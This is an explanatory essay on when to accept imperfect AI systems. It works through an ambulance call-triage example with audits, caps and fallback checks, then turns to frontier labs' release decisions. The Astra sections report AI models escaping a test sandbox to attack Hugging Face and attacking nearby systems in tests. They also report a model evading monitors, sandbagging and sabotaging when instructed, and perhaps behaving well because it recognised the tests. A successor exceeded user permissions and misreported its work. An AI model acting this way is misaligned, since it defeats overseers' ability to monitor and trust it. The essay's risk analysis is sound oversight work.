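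### The Pentagon's argument for speed

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), set out its AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January. In it, the secretary tells commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system pursues the aims its users intend. Under the strategy, new models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

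The secretary also wants to eliminate "blockers", and the same sentence lists security authorisations, testing and certification. This could mean removing whatever slows the tests down, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the tests themselves are among the blockers.

The argument against delay is serious. If an enemy adopts a useful system first, soldiers may die because of the delay, just as patients die while an ambulance service hesitates. Even HSE accepts that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war. The Department of War also plans to give systems to operators and gather feedback "within days not years". Real use may well expose failures that nobody thought to test for.

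Critics doubt that the department could tell a good system from a bad one at this speed. War on the Rocks reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary, roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a law article, argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". The Nation (2026) says the memo offers no real guidance on obeying the laws of armed conflict. A Council on Foreign Relations article accepts that moving too slowly could give adversaries an advantage, but recommends independent vetting and phased deployment.

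The memo's bigger weakness is that it compares two risks without estimating either. The ambulance service at least knows that its call-takers make 400 dangerous errors a year. The department orders its staff to measure the speed of deployment, the use of AI and its effect on missions, but the public text does not require anyone to count failures. It is therefore unclear how the secretary would find out that the comparison was wrong. The comparison might also be right for the armed forces as a whole but wrong for a particular system, and a risk owner has to sign for one system at a time. A month's delay could matter a great deal for missile defence and hardly at all for an assistant that handles travel expenses.

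### Two hundred errors against four hundred

European transport regulators have a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as good overall as what already exists. The AI system's test result easily meets this requirement. That might mean little if the control room were badly understaffed, because the call-takers' error rate would then be a poor standard.

The service receives about 23 calls an hour. If a shared fault made the AI system misjudge every call, in less than nine hours it would make as many errors as it prevents in a year, which is 200. A real fault would take longer because many callers can safely wait, but it could still cancel the system's advantage quickly.

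| What turns out to be true | Dangerous errors in the year if the service accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's figure of 1 in 10,000 is right | 20 | 400 |
| The true rate is at the tested limit | 200 | 400 |
| As above, plus a fault on 1 call in 10 for a week | About 580 | 400 |
| As above, but the fault affects every call for a day | About 750 | 400 |

Accepting the AI system is better in the first two futures and worse in the others. Over many years, the system would still have the better average unless a day as bad as the last of these futures came more often than about once every three years. This is a strong but not conclusive argument for accepting it.

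The timing of errors affects how much harm they do. The call-takers make about one dangerous error a day, and if the patient gets worse and somebody rings again, there is often an ambulance to send. If, within one hour, the system wrongly tells 20 patients to wait, their second calls will also arrive together, and the service may run out of ambulances. The errors then also harm callers whose calls the system sorted correctly.

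The errors may also fall mostly on one group, such as people with a particular speech impairment, who could then be much worse off than before. One approach to risk that HSE describes starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. On that view, those callers have a legitimate complaint even though the total number of errors has halved. A count of dangerous errors also doesn't measure how serious each one is. The AI system could make fewer dangerous errors than the call-takers and still do more harm if it tended to miss cardiac arrests while they mostly misjudged broken hips.

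The head of operations therefore needs to know, besides the error rate, how long a fault could continue before somebody noticed it and gave the calls back to the call-takers. If a fault could last only an hour, even a total failure would cause about 23 dangerous errors, and it would be hard to justify refusing the system while the call-takers make 400 a year. If a fault on one call in ten could go unnoticed for a month, it would cause nearly 1,700, more than the call-takers make in four years. Unless the service could shorten that time, the head of operations should refuse the system as offered.

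## Can limits on use make such a system acceptable?

The service can attach conditions to its acceptance of the AI system. These can limit how many calls the system's mistakes affect and how long the mistakes continue, though they don't make the system more reliable. A fuse does the same for a faulty kettle. It responds only to the current, so it works without anyone knowing what is wrong, and it leaves the fault unrepaired. A component that could otherwise cause unlimited harm can therefore be part of a service whose total harm is limited, as long as something outside the component enforces that limit.

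### A narrower task

The simplest limit is to give the system less to do. The ambulance service already has to keep calls that need an interpreter away from the system, because the supplier never tested it on them. The service can also let the system rate calls but not dispatch ambulances. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, looks for evidence that an AI system works within its "declared operational domain", the conditions in which its makers say it can operate.

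This limit fails when the system receives calls it was not meant to handle. A caller may begin in fluent English and then hand the phone to a grandmother who speaks none. Managers also expand what the system is used for. If three call-takers are off sick on a Saturday night, a supervisor has a good reason to give it the interpreter calls as well, and probably nothing will go wrong the first time.

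### A simple check that can take over

When aircraft engineers want to use a component they cannot verify, they can surround it with simpler parts that they can verify, an approach called runtime assurance. Brat and Pai's NASA report, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023), describes a monitor that watches for danger, a backup that can do the job safely (though perhaps less well), and a switch between the component and the backup. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the learned component's authority without trying to make it fully verifiable.

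Some military aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system of this kind. It warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot does not respond, takes control and steers the aircraft clear. In this case, the pilot is the unreliable component and the system is the backup. A person can also be the backup, according to AI Standards Hub's summary of an aviation standard from the standards body ASTM.

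The ambulance service could add a short list of fixed rules that an engineer can check line by line. Under these rules, the service would send an ambulance whenever a caller reports that the patient is not breathing or will not wake up, regardless of the AI system's rating.

According to Brat and Pai, a check like this must be simpler than the component, it must monitor something observable, and whatever disables the component must not also disable the check or the backup. The ambulance rules could easily fail the last condition, because they would probably read the same automatic transcript as the AI system. If the transcript turns "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing", both will go wrong. Having a call-taker ask about breathing and record the answer by pressing a key would remove that shared cause of failure.

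Engineers disagree about whether a good check makes a weak component acceptable. ASTM allows runtime assurance instead of design-stage assurance of the component, but warns designers in its standard not to use it to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai would keep the usual obligations on the component as a second layer of defence. Their approach is safer for the ambulance service, because its rules would catch only emergencies that callers describe plainly.

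A check that worked by itself would be very valuable, because the supplier could then update the AI system every month without a new safety case. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is possible. They show that a common design falls short. Suppose that a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe proposals, and that the AI system may try again after each rejection. If the tries are independent, the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through within k tries is

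1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

which is 40 per cent for ten tries and 92 per cent for fifty. A system that plans where ambulances should wait, and submits plan after plan until one passes, would wear the check down without any ill intent.

The remedy is for the check to work out a complete list of safe actions without looking at the proposals, and to control the chance that the list contains any unsafe action. The AI system can then pick anything on the list. If it cannot bypass the check, replacing it with a worse system makes the service less useful but does not raise the upper limit on risk. The risks still add up over many decisions. If each list has a 1 in a million chance of containing an unsafe action, the chance of at least one failure in a year of 200,000 decisions could be as high as 20 per cent, before counting any flaw in the backup.

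No check can separate situations that look the same to it. A caller might describe both a faint and a stroke as a "funny turn". If the check receives identical information in both cases and stops 95 per cent of the strokes from waiting, it must also stop 95 per cent of the faints. Wan and colleagues prove a general version,

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of passing something unsafe in one situation, β is the chance of failing to pass what is safe in the other, and δ measures how different the available information is. For the two funny turns δ is zero, so the error rates must add up to at least 1. Asking whether the patient can raise both arms would increase δ, and better software would not.

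### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Human review stops a mistake only if the reviewer notices it and overrules the machine. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested this in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They showed 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 fictional patients each, with an AI-written recommendation for every case. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. On average, the clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less, but they still accepted half of them (374 of 748), even though they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right. They also rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones.

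Training does not seem to eliminate this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent.

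Experience helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who believed they were testing a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

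Other experiments found much less of this. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people gave their own answer before they saw the AI system's. Members of the public then switched to a wrong answer on its advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and cadets at the US military academy did so 3.9 per cent of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of about 7 per cent in pathology. Time pressure did not raise that rate, but it seemed to draw people closer to the wrong answer. Answering first may protect people, because it gives them something to compare the advice with.

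Choudhury and colleagues had no comparison group working without the AI system. Some reviewers might have made the same mistake on their own, so the 50 per cent figure may overstate the harm done by the advice.

The evidence closest to the ambulance service shows the opposite failure. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) used a model to analyse emergency calls in Copenhagen. When the model flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert. In 654 calls about confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They missed 22 arrests with the alert on the screen. More than four in five alerts were false, which may explain why dispatchers paid them so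 little attention. But following every alert would have meant recognising 54 more arrests and sending 2.7 per cent more emergency ambulances.

These results give the head of operations only a very wide range for how many dangerous errors call-takers would miss. At the tested limit of 200 a year, they would let 100 through if they accept half of the wrong ratings, and 20 if they accept a tenth. The service could measure how often its own call-takers accept wrong ratings by planting errors in simulated calls.

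It could also try to improve that rate. Shaw and Nave studied what they call cognitive surrender, the uncritical acceptance of a chatbot's answers (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In one experiment with 450 participants, a small bonus and instant feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent, though most people still accepted it, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Overruling the system should therefore take no more clicks than agreeing with it. Reviewers also need permission to overrule it, and TechDispatch (2025), a bulletin from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists that permission among the things organisations wrongly assume reviewers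 have.

A better AI system makes the reviewer's job harder. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the rarer the errors are, the more an organisation must pay to keep people vigilant (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). If a system made one dangerous error in every 1,000 calls, a call-taker who confirms 60 ratings a shift would encounter one about every 17 shifts.

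### Caps, stages and the way back

Reviewers also run out of time. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that review becomes nominal once the number of items times the time each one needs persistently exceeds the time reviewers have. If that workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the problem by only 2.6 years, so Naito would cap the number of items instead. The argument is about places such as patent offices, where anyone can use AI to submit more. It applies less to an ambulance service, because AI does not make medical emergencies more frequent.

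A cap on use also limits harm directly. If the AI system may sort only 100 calls a day, it can make at most 100 dangerous errors a day, even if it fails completely. The cap is useless if a single failure could do unlimited harm, and it won't last if managers raise it whenever the queue grows.

With a staged release, the service starts with a few calls and adds more as each stage goes well, so a fault affects fewer people before somebody notices it. But a trial in April doesn't test how the system performs in an August heatwave. A stage can also turn into ordinary service if nobody limits its length, and OMB sets no limit for the pilots it exempts.

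Switching back to the call-takers limits how long a fault lasts only if they are still there. In Copenhagen, the model processed just 75 per cent of calls due to downtime, which did little harm because dispatchers were answering every call anyway. The ambulance service could rehearse the switch by giving all calls to the call-takers for one unannounced hour each month and measuring how long callers wait.

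### How long would a hidden fault last?

Suppose an update makes the AI system mishandle 1 call in 100. The ambulance service takes about 548 calls a day, so the fault produces between five and six dangerous errors a day. Clinicians audit a random 5 per cent of calls and recognise every error they hear.

Each mishandled call has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the audit, so the first one the clinicians catch is, on average, the 20th, after about 3.7 days. But it could take longer. The chance that they miss n mishandled calls in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. To be 95 per cent sure of a catch, the service must therefore allow for 59 mishandled calls, or about 11 days.

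| Share of calls audited | Average mishandled calls up to first catch | Average days | Mishandled calls for 95% certainty | Clinician time per day, at 5 minutes a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18 | 299 | About 30 minutes |
| 5% | 20 | 3.7 | 59 | 2.3 hours |
| 10% | 10 | 1.8 | 29 | 4.6 hours |
| 20% | 5 | 0.9 | 14 | 9.1 hours |

If 1 dangerous error in 20 is fatal, a fault would kill one person on average, and three in an unlucky case. The call-takers would make 4 dangerous errors in the same 3.7 days. If the system otherwise prevents 200 errors a year, about ten such faults a year would cancel that benefit, so on these numbers the fault is tolerable.

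The average of 20 mishandled calls before the first catch does not depend on how common the fault is. A fault on 1 call in 10 would reach that number in less than nine hours, while a fault on 1 call in 5,000 would take half a year. These figures assume that clinicians listen to the calls at once and recognise every error. If they review the recordings a week late, the 1-in-100 fault causes another 38 mishandled calls. If they recognise only half of the errors, the average doubles to 40.

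The service can find the fault after fewer mishandled calls without hiring anyone. The dangerous errors are among the calls that the system rates as able to wait, so clinicians should audit only those. If half of all calls get that rating, the same 27 audits a day cover 10 per cent of them, and clinicians find the fault after an average of 10 mishandled calls. A staged release helps even more. If the system sorts only 27 calls a day at first and clinicians audit them all, finding the fault still takes 3.7 days on average, but they catch the first mishandled call.

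A fault that affects every call would reach about 23 callers in the first hour, so even a same-day audit is too slow. To catch it sooner, the service needs an automatic monitor, such as an alarm that sounds when the share of calls rated as able to wait jumps.

An audit can catch a dangerous error even when the system has no new fault. At the tested limit, the system makes 200 dangerous errors in an ordinary year, and a 5 per cent audit would find about ten of them. If the service waited for a second caught error before stopping the system, a real fault would by then have led to about 40 mishandled calls. Stopping at the first does little harm if the call-takers are still there. A day without the system adds about half a dangerous error, so ten false alarms a year, each stopping it for a day, would add about five.

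### What makes a condition real?

A promise to "monitor performance and take appropriate action" commits no one to anything. The head of operations could set definite conditions instead. For example, version 1 may sort calls in English until 31 August. By the end of each day, clinicians audit 27 of the calls it rated as able to wait. If they find one dangerous error, the shift supervisor returns all calls to the call-takers within ten minutes. Only the head of operations and the medical director, acting together, can restart the system.

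The trigger is a number, so two people who disagree about the system will still agree on whether to stop it. The supervisor is in the building at three in the morning and can stop the system without anyone's permission. The end date means the system stops unless somebody signs again, so it won't keep running just because everybody is too busy to decide.

The version number means that the system must be accepted again after a change. OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", which it defines as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Using the same software for a new purpose can also count. A supplier is unlikely to call its own monthly update significant, so the service should treat every update as significant until somebody shows otherwise, and send it back to the 27-call stage.

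Suppose instead that clinicians audit the calls but nobody has the power to switch the system off. A fault on 1 call in 100 would cause 2,000 dangerous errors in a year. The clinicians would find and record about 100 of them, but patients would suffer the same harm as if the service had accepted the system without conditions. The official has then accepted the whole risk, even if the acceptance is recorded as conditional. This may be worse than plain acceptance, because the condition may have persuaded an official to sign who would otherwise have refused.

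The power to stop the system can also disappear after the official signs. The board may announce the savings, or the service may let half its call-takers go, and then the supervisor can no longer carry out the condition. Keeping enough call-takers therefore has to be a condition too. The Ministry of Defence could enforce its proviso on the army bridges because it held back the makers' money. Any conditional approval, including the one FedRAMP gave Microsoft's cloud, raises the question of who would stop the system if a condition went unmet, and whether they could bear the consequences.

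### Harm that no limit contains

Audits, staged rollouts and switching back to the old system all depend on noticing one failure to prevent the next. An ambulance service can accept that, since its call-takers already make fatal mistakes one at a time. These limits are inadequate for a system whose first failure could do irreversible harm on a large scale, such as one that controls the valves at a chemical plant. That system needs a limit that acts before the harm, such as a verified check or a physical lock. If engineers cannot build one, the official should refuse the system.

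Audits also fail when nobody can detect the harm. An employer whose AI system rejects good applicants never sees how well they would have done the job, so an auditor has no correct answer to compare the system's decision with. Reviewers may not notice a bias either. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its makers had programmed it to be fair. If auditors recognise none of the errors, any number can occur before one is caught, even if they audit every case.

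A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back. Strangers can copy them, and the developer cannot enforce a cap, trigger or end date on the copies. An ambulance service can still turn off its own copy of such a model. The developer has no way to turn off copies held by others, so it needs all its evidence before releasing the weights.

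## How do frontier AI companies decide whether to release a model?

Frontier AI companies mostly keep their best models' weights on their own servers, so they can switch a model off after releasing it. But that doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. The leading companies therefore have a release gate, a point at which they must use evidence specified in advance to decide whether to deploy a model.

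### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers very large-scale harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to it: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards against this before it releases the model. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert design a new pathogen, and OpenAI needs safeguards even to continue developing it.

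At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. The chief executive is therefore the risk owner, and has the same conflict of interest as any official who wants the system. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The advisory group resembles the independent reviewer in a US federal agency, because the risk owner must hear its advice but may reject it.

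OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that it can measure. It cannot yet measure well enough a model's ability to undermine safeguards or to do badly in tests on purpose, so it calls these "research categories" and gives them no threshold. This leaves out some of the dangers that are hardest to bound, although a threshold that nobody can test for would be little help in deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI partly makes up for the gap by requiring that the safeguards of any model at High or Critical withstand whatever ability to undermine them its testers discover.

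OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations, sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers manipulation and loss of control over a model. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must add safeguards before deploying the model. If it accepts the risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. The head of operations could usefully record the same things when accepting a risk.

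OpenAI mostly describes its limits as tiers of ability, so "acceptable" doesn't correspond to a probability that an outsider could check. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making what it calls a "holistic judgment".

The framework serves two sets of rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar framework, including protection against theft of the model, and OpenAI uses the same document as its public summary. Developers must also report serious safety incidents. Both sets of rules require a company to have a process for deciding whether to release a model and to describe that process, but the company runs it, and neither set requires a regulator to approve the model before release.

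Google DeepMind and Anthropic also set their own conditions for release. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a capability threshold needs a safety case that an internal governance body finds adequate before general release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and version 3 of the policy relies instead on risk reports and outside review. Reviewers can embarrass a company that releases a dangerous model, but they can't block the release the way a binding commitment to pause would have.

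### When a company cannot rule out a danger

Companies often cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI cannot tell, it treats the threshold as crossed, even without direct evidence. It also treats a one-off test result as a lower limit on what the model can do, because better tools or prompts may bring out abilities that the testers missed.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can break into 1 in 10 well-protected computer systems, and its new model fails against all 20 systems in a test. A model exactly at the threshold would fail all 20 times about 12 per cent of the time, so the company cannot confidently rule out that its model has reached the threshold. With 30 failures out of 30, that probability falls to 4 per cent, which is below the conventional 5 per cent cutoff for ruling it out. This assumes that the 30 systems are a fair sample and that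 the testers elicited the model's full ability, and neither is easy to show.

Without the rule, a company that hardly tested its model would find no danger and could release it. The rule requires that company to build expensive safeguards, which it can avoid only by testing thoroughly. The US military's software standard has a similar effect, because leaving out the required analysis raises the risk level.

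However, the rule applies only to what the model can do. Once OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed, it has to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it has no equivalent rule for that decision. It could hardly adopt one, because nobody can rule out that a safeguard will fail, so the rule would stop it from ever releasing a capable model. The strictest part of the process therefore determines only whether a model needs safeguards, and OpenAI still has to judge whether they are good enough.

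### Astra, from August to September

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold to a real model in the summer of 2026. In July, two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. These included Astra, which was not involved in the incident.

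On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

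Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued work that met its new requirements, which is consistent with the framework if those requirements count as the missing standard. In that case, however, OpenAI was writing the standard when the model was already finished or nearly finished. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

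OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research under the new standard. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. This is much closer to a real condition than a promise to take appropriate action, because staff who are still unsure are expected to stop.

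By 1 September OpenAI no longer doubted the model's ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it at a well-protected browser, and it produced an attack that could take over a computer if the user opened a single file. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

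OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Most of the evidence for the release compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. The figures come from *Path to Astra* and from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing disguised requests for help with cyberattacks | 59% refused | 91.5% refused |
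| Attacking nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as often |
| How well monitors can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning | Better | Worse |

The first result is a large improvement, but 8.5 per cent of the disguised requests still got past the model's refusals. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had that chance, about 6 in 10 attackers would succeed within ten tries. OpenAI also has software that looks for misuse across a conversation, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and staff who respond to new attacks. The remaining risk depends on how often the refusals and these other safeguards all fail together, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

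The second test was a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from the evaluation in that incident, along with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Astra never did so. How reassuring this is depends on how many tests were run and whether Astra recognised that it was being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well in order to pass.

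The last row of the table is the most troubling, because monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release. When OpenAI told Astra to hide from its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. It was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitors in the coding simulation relied on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags may be due to better concealment. OpenAI answers that the evasion occurred largely when it instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. That reply is fair for ordinary use, but less convincing for the rare case in which the model misbehaves and the monitor has to catch it.

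This evidence shows that Astra was probably safer than Sol in ordinary use, at least on OpenAI's tests, but not how much risk remained with a far more capable model. Limiting access seems a better justification for the release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, and gave only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber abilities. Even if every other safeguard had been weaker than OpenAI thought, fewer people could have exploited the weaknesses.

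Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged those limits would also prevent some legitimate work by people trying to protect their own systems. OpenAI's monitors could also stop harmless tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, particularly long ones. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but in a product that another business had built on Astra, the task would stop.

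If an ambulance service's supplier had built its call-sorting system on Astra, a false alarm at OpenAI could halt the system in the middle of an emergency call. The safeguard that made the model acceptable to OpenAI would add a new way for the ambulance service's system to fail, so the service would need a call-taker ready to take over.

### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its title.

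Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. It was worse at staying within what the user had allowed it to do and at reporting its work accurately to the user. Other reports described the model going beyond its task without asking and trying to use outside tools in unsafe ways.

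OpenAI gave up a good deal by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. People expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But its two faults were particularly serious in a model meant to work alone, because a user can't easily notice when an agent exceeds its instructions and then reports that it didn't. The faults were a reason to supervise the model more closely, which would have reduced its main benefit.

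The refusal follows from how OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra, even though neither fault involves a capability threshold. Astra had already passed the Critical threshold, and OpenAI argued that it was still safe to release partly because it was well aligned and stayed within its limits. A successor that was worse in these respects would have weakened that argument, even if it was no better at hacking.

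On 28 September OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. Such a requirement would partly meet the objection of Feakins and colleagues that AI companies start their safety cases when the model is finished. GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the timing matters. By the time OpenAI found the faults, it had already paid for the training and could only release the model, repair it or shelve it.

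A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 50 days after the refusal. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Seven weeks is a short delay for most purposes, but OpenAI could not have known in September how long the next version would take.

### Is it easier to refuse a step backwards?

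OpenAI spoke of a bar, which suggests an absolute standard, but Jain's reasons were comparisons with the previous model. A comparison is probably easier to defend inside a company. Someone who wants to refuse a model because it exceeds its instructions in 2 per cent of tasks has to explain why 2 per cent is too many. If the previous model did so in only 1 per cent, those who want to release the new one have to explain why the company should accept double the rate.

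Comparing a model with its predecessor also avoids some of the problems with tests. A test that is harder than real work makes both models look worse, but the comparison may still be sound. Refusing also does less harm, since customers can continue to use the predecessor. If the head of operations refuses the ambulance system, patients still face 400 dangerous errors a year, but when OpenAI refused GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had a model that had done better on both of the tests in question.

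The comparison can still produce false alarms. A company that runs 20 independent safety tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a decline, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one such result even if the new model is as safe as the old one. If the company refuses release after any decline, it will shelve many good models, and its staff will soon learn to explain declines away. It should decide beforehand which tests can block a release and how large a decline must be to do so.

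If models can recognise tests, comparing a new model's scores with its predecessor's can be misleading. The new model may score worse only because it recognises fewer of the tests and shows its ordinary behaviour more often, or better only because it recognises more of them. The company would have to find out whether the two models differ in how often they recognise tests before it could trust the comparison.

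More fundamentally, a predecessor may be a bad standard. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked nearby systems in 56 per cent of the tests based on the Hugging Face incident, so a model that did so in 30 per cent would have been an improvement but still plainly unfit for release. A model with a new ability may also have no useful predecessor. A clear decline in something important is therefore often enough to justify refusal, but a company needs more than the absence of a decline to justify release.

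The ambulance service can use this method to check the supplier's monthly updates by running the old and new versions on the same 3,000 recordings. Suppose the new version makes dangerous errors on five recordings that the old version got right, and the reverse never happens. If the versions were equally good, all five disagreements would go against the new one only about 3 per cent of the time. The service can then refuse the update and keep version 1, losing almost nothing. It should also compare each update with version 1 itself, to avoid the moving baseline that Ziosi and colleagues warn about.

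### Refusals by Anthropic and by the government

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continued.

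OpenAI refused a model because of bad test results, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. The delay is therefore closer to a risk owner's decision not to start a project because the organisation isn't ready. That is the easiest time to refuse, since nobody has yet spent the money or promised the product. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates the delay's median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days. That estimate is for the whole field, in which competitors carry on, and does not measure how much safer the extra six weeks will make Anthropic's own next model.

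Anthropic made this decision nine months after dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, so a company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But the chief executive who ordered the delay can also end it, and Anthropic itself judges whether the filters have improved, which is the condition for resuming releases.

The US government has also stopped a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to companies' top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release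 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

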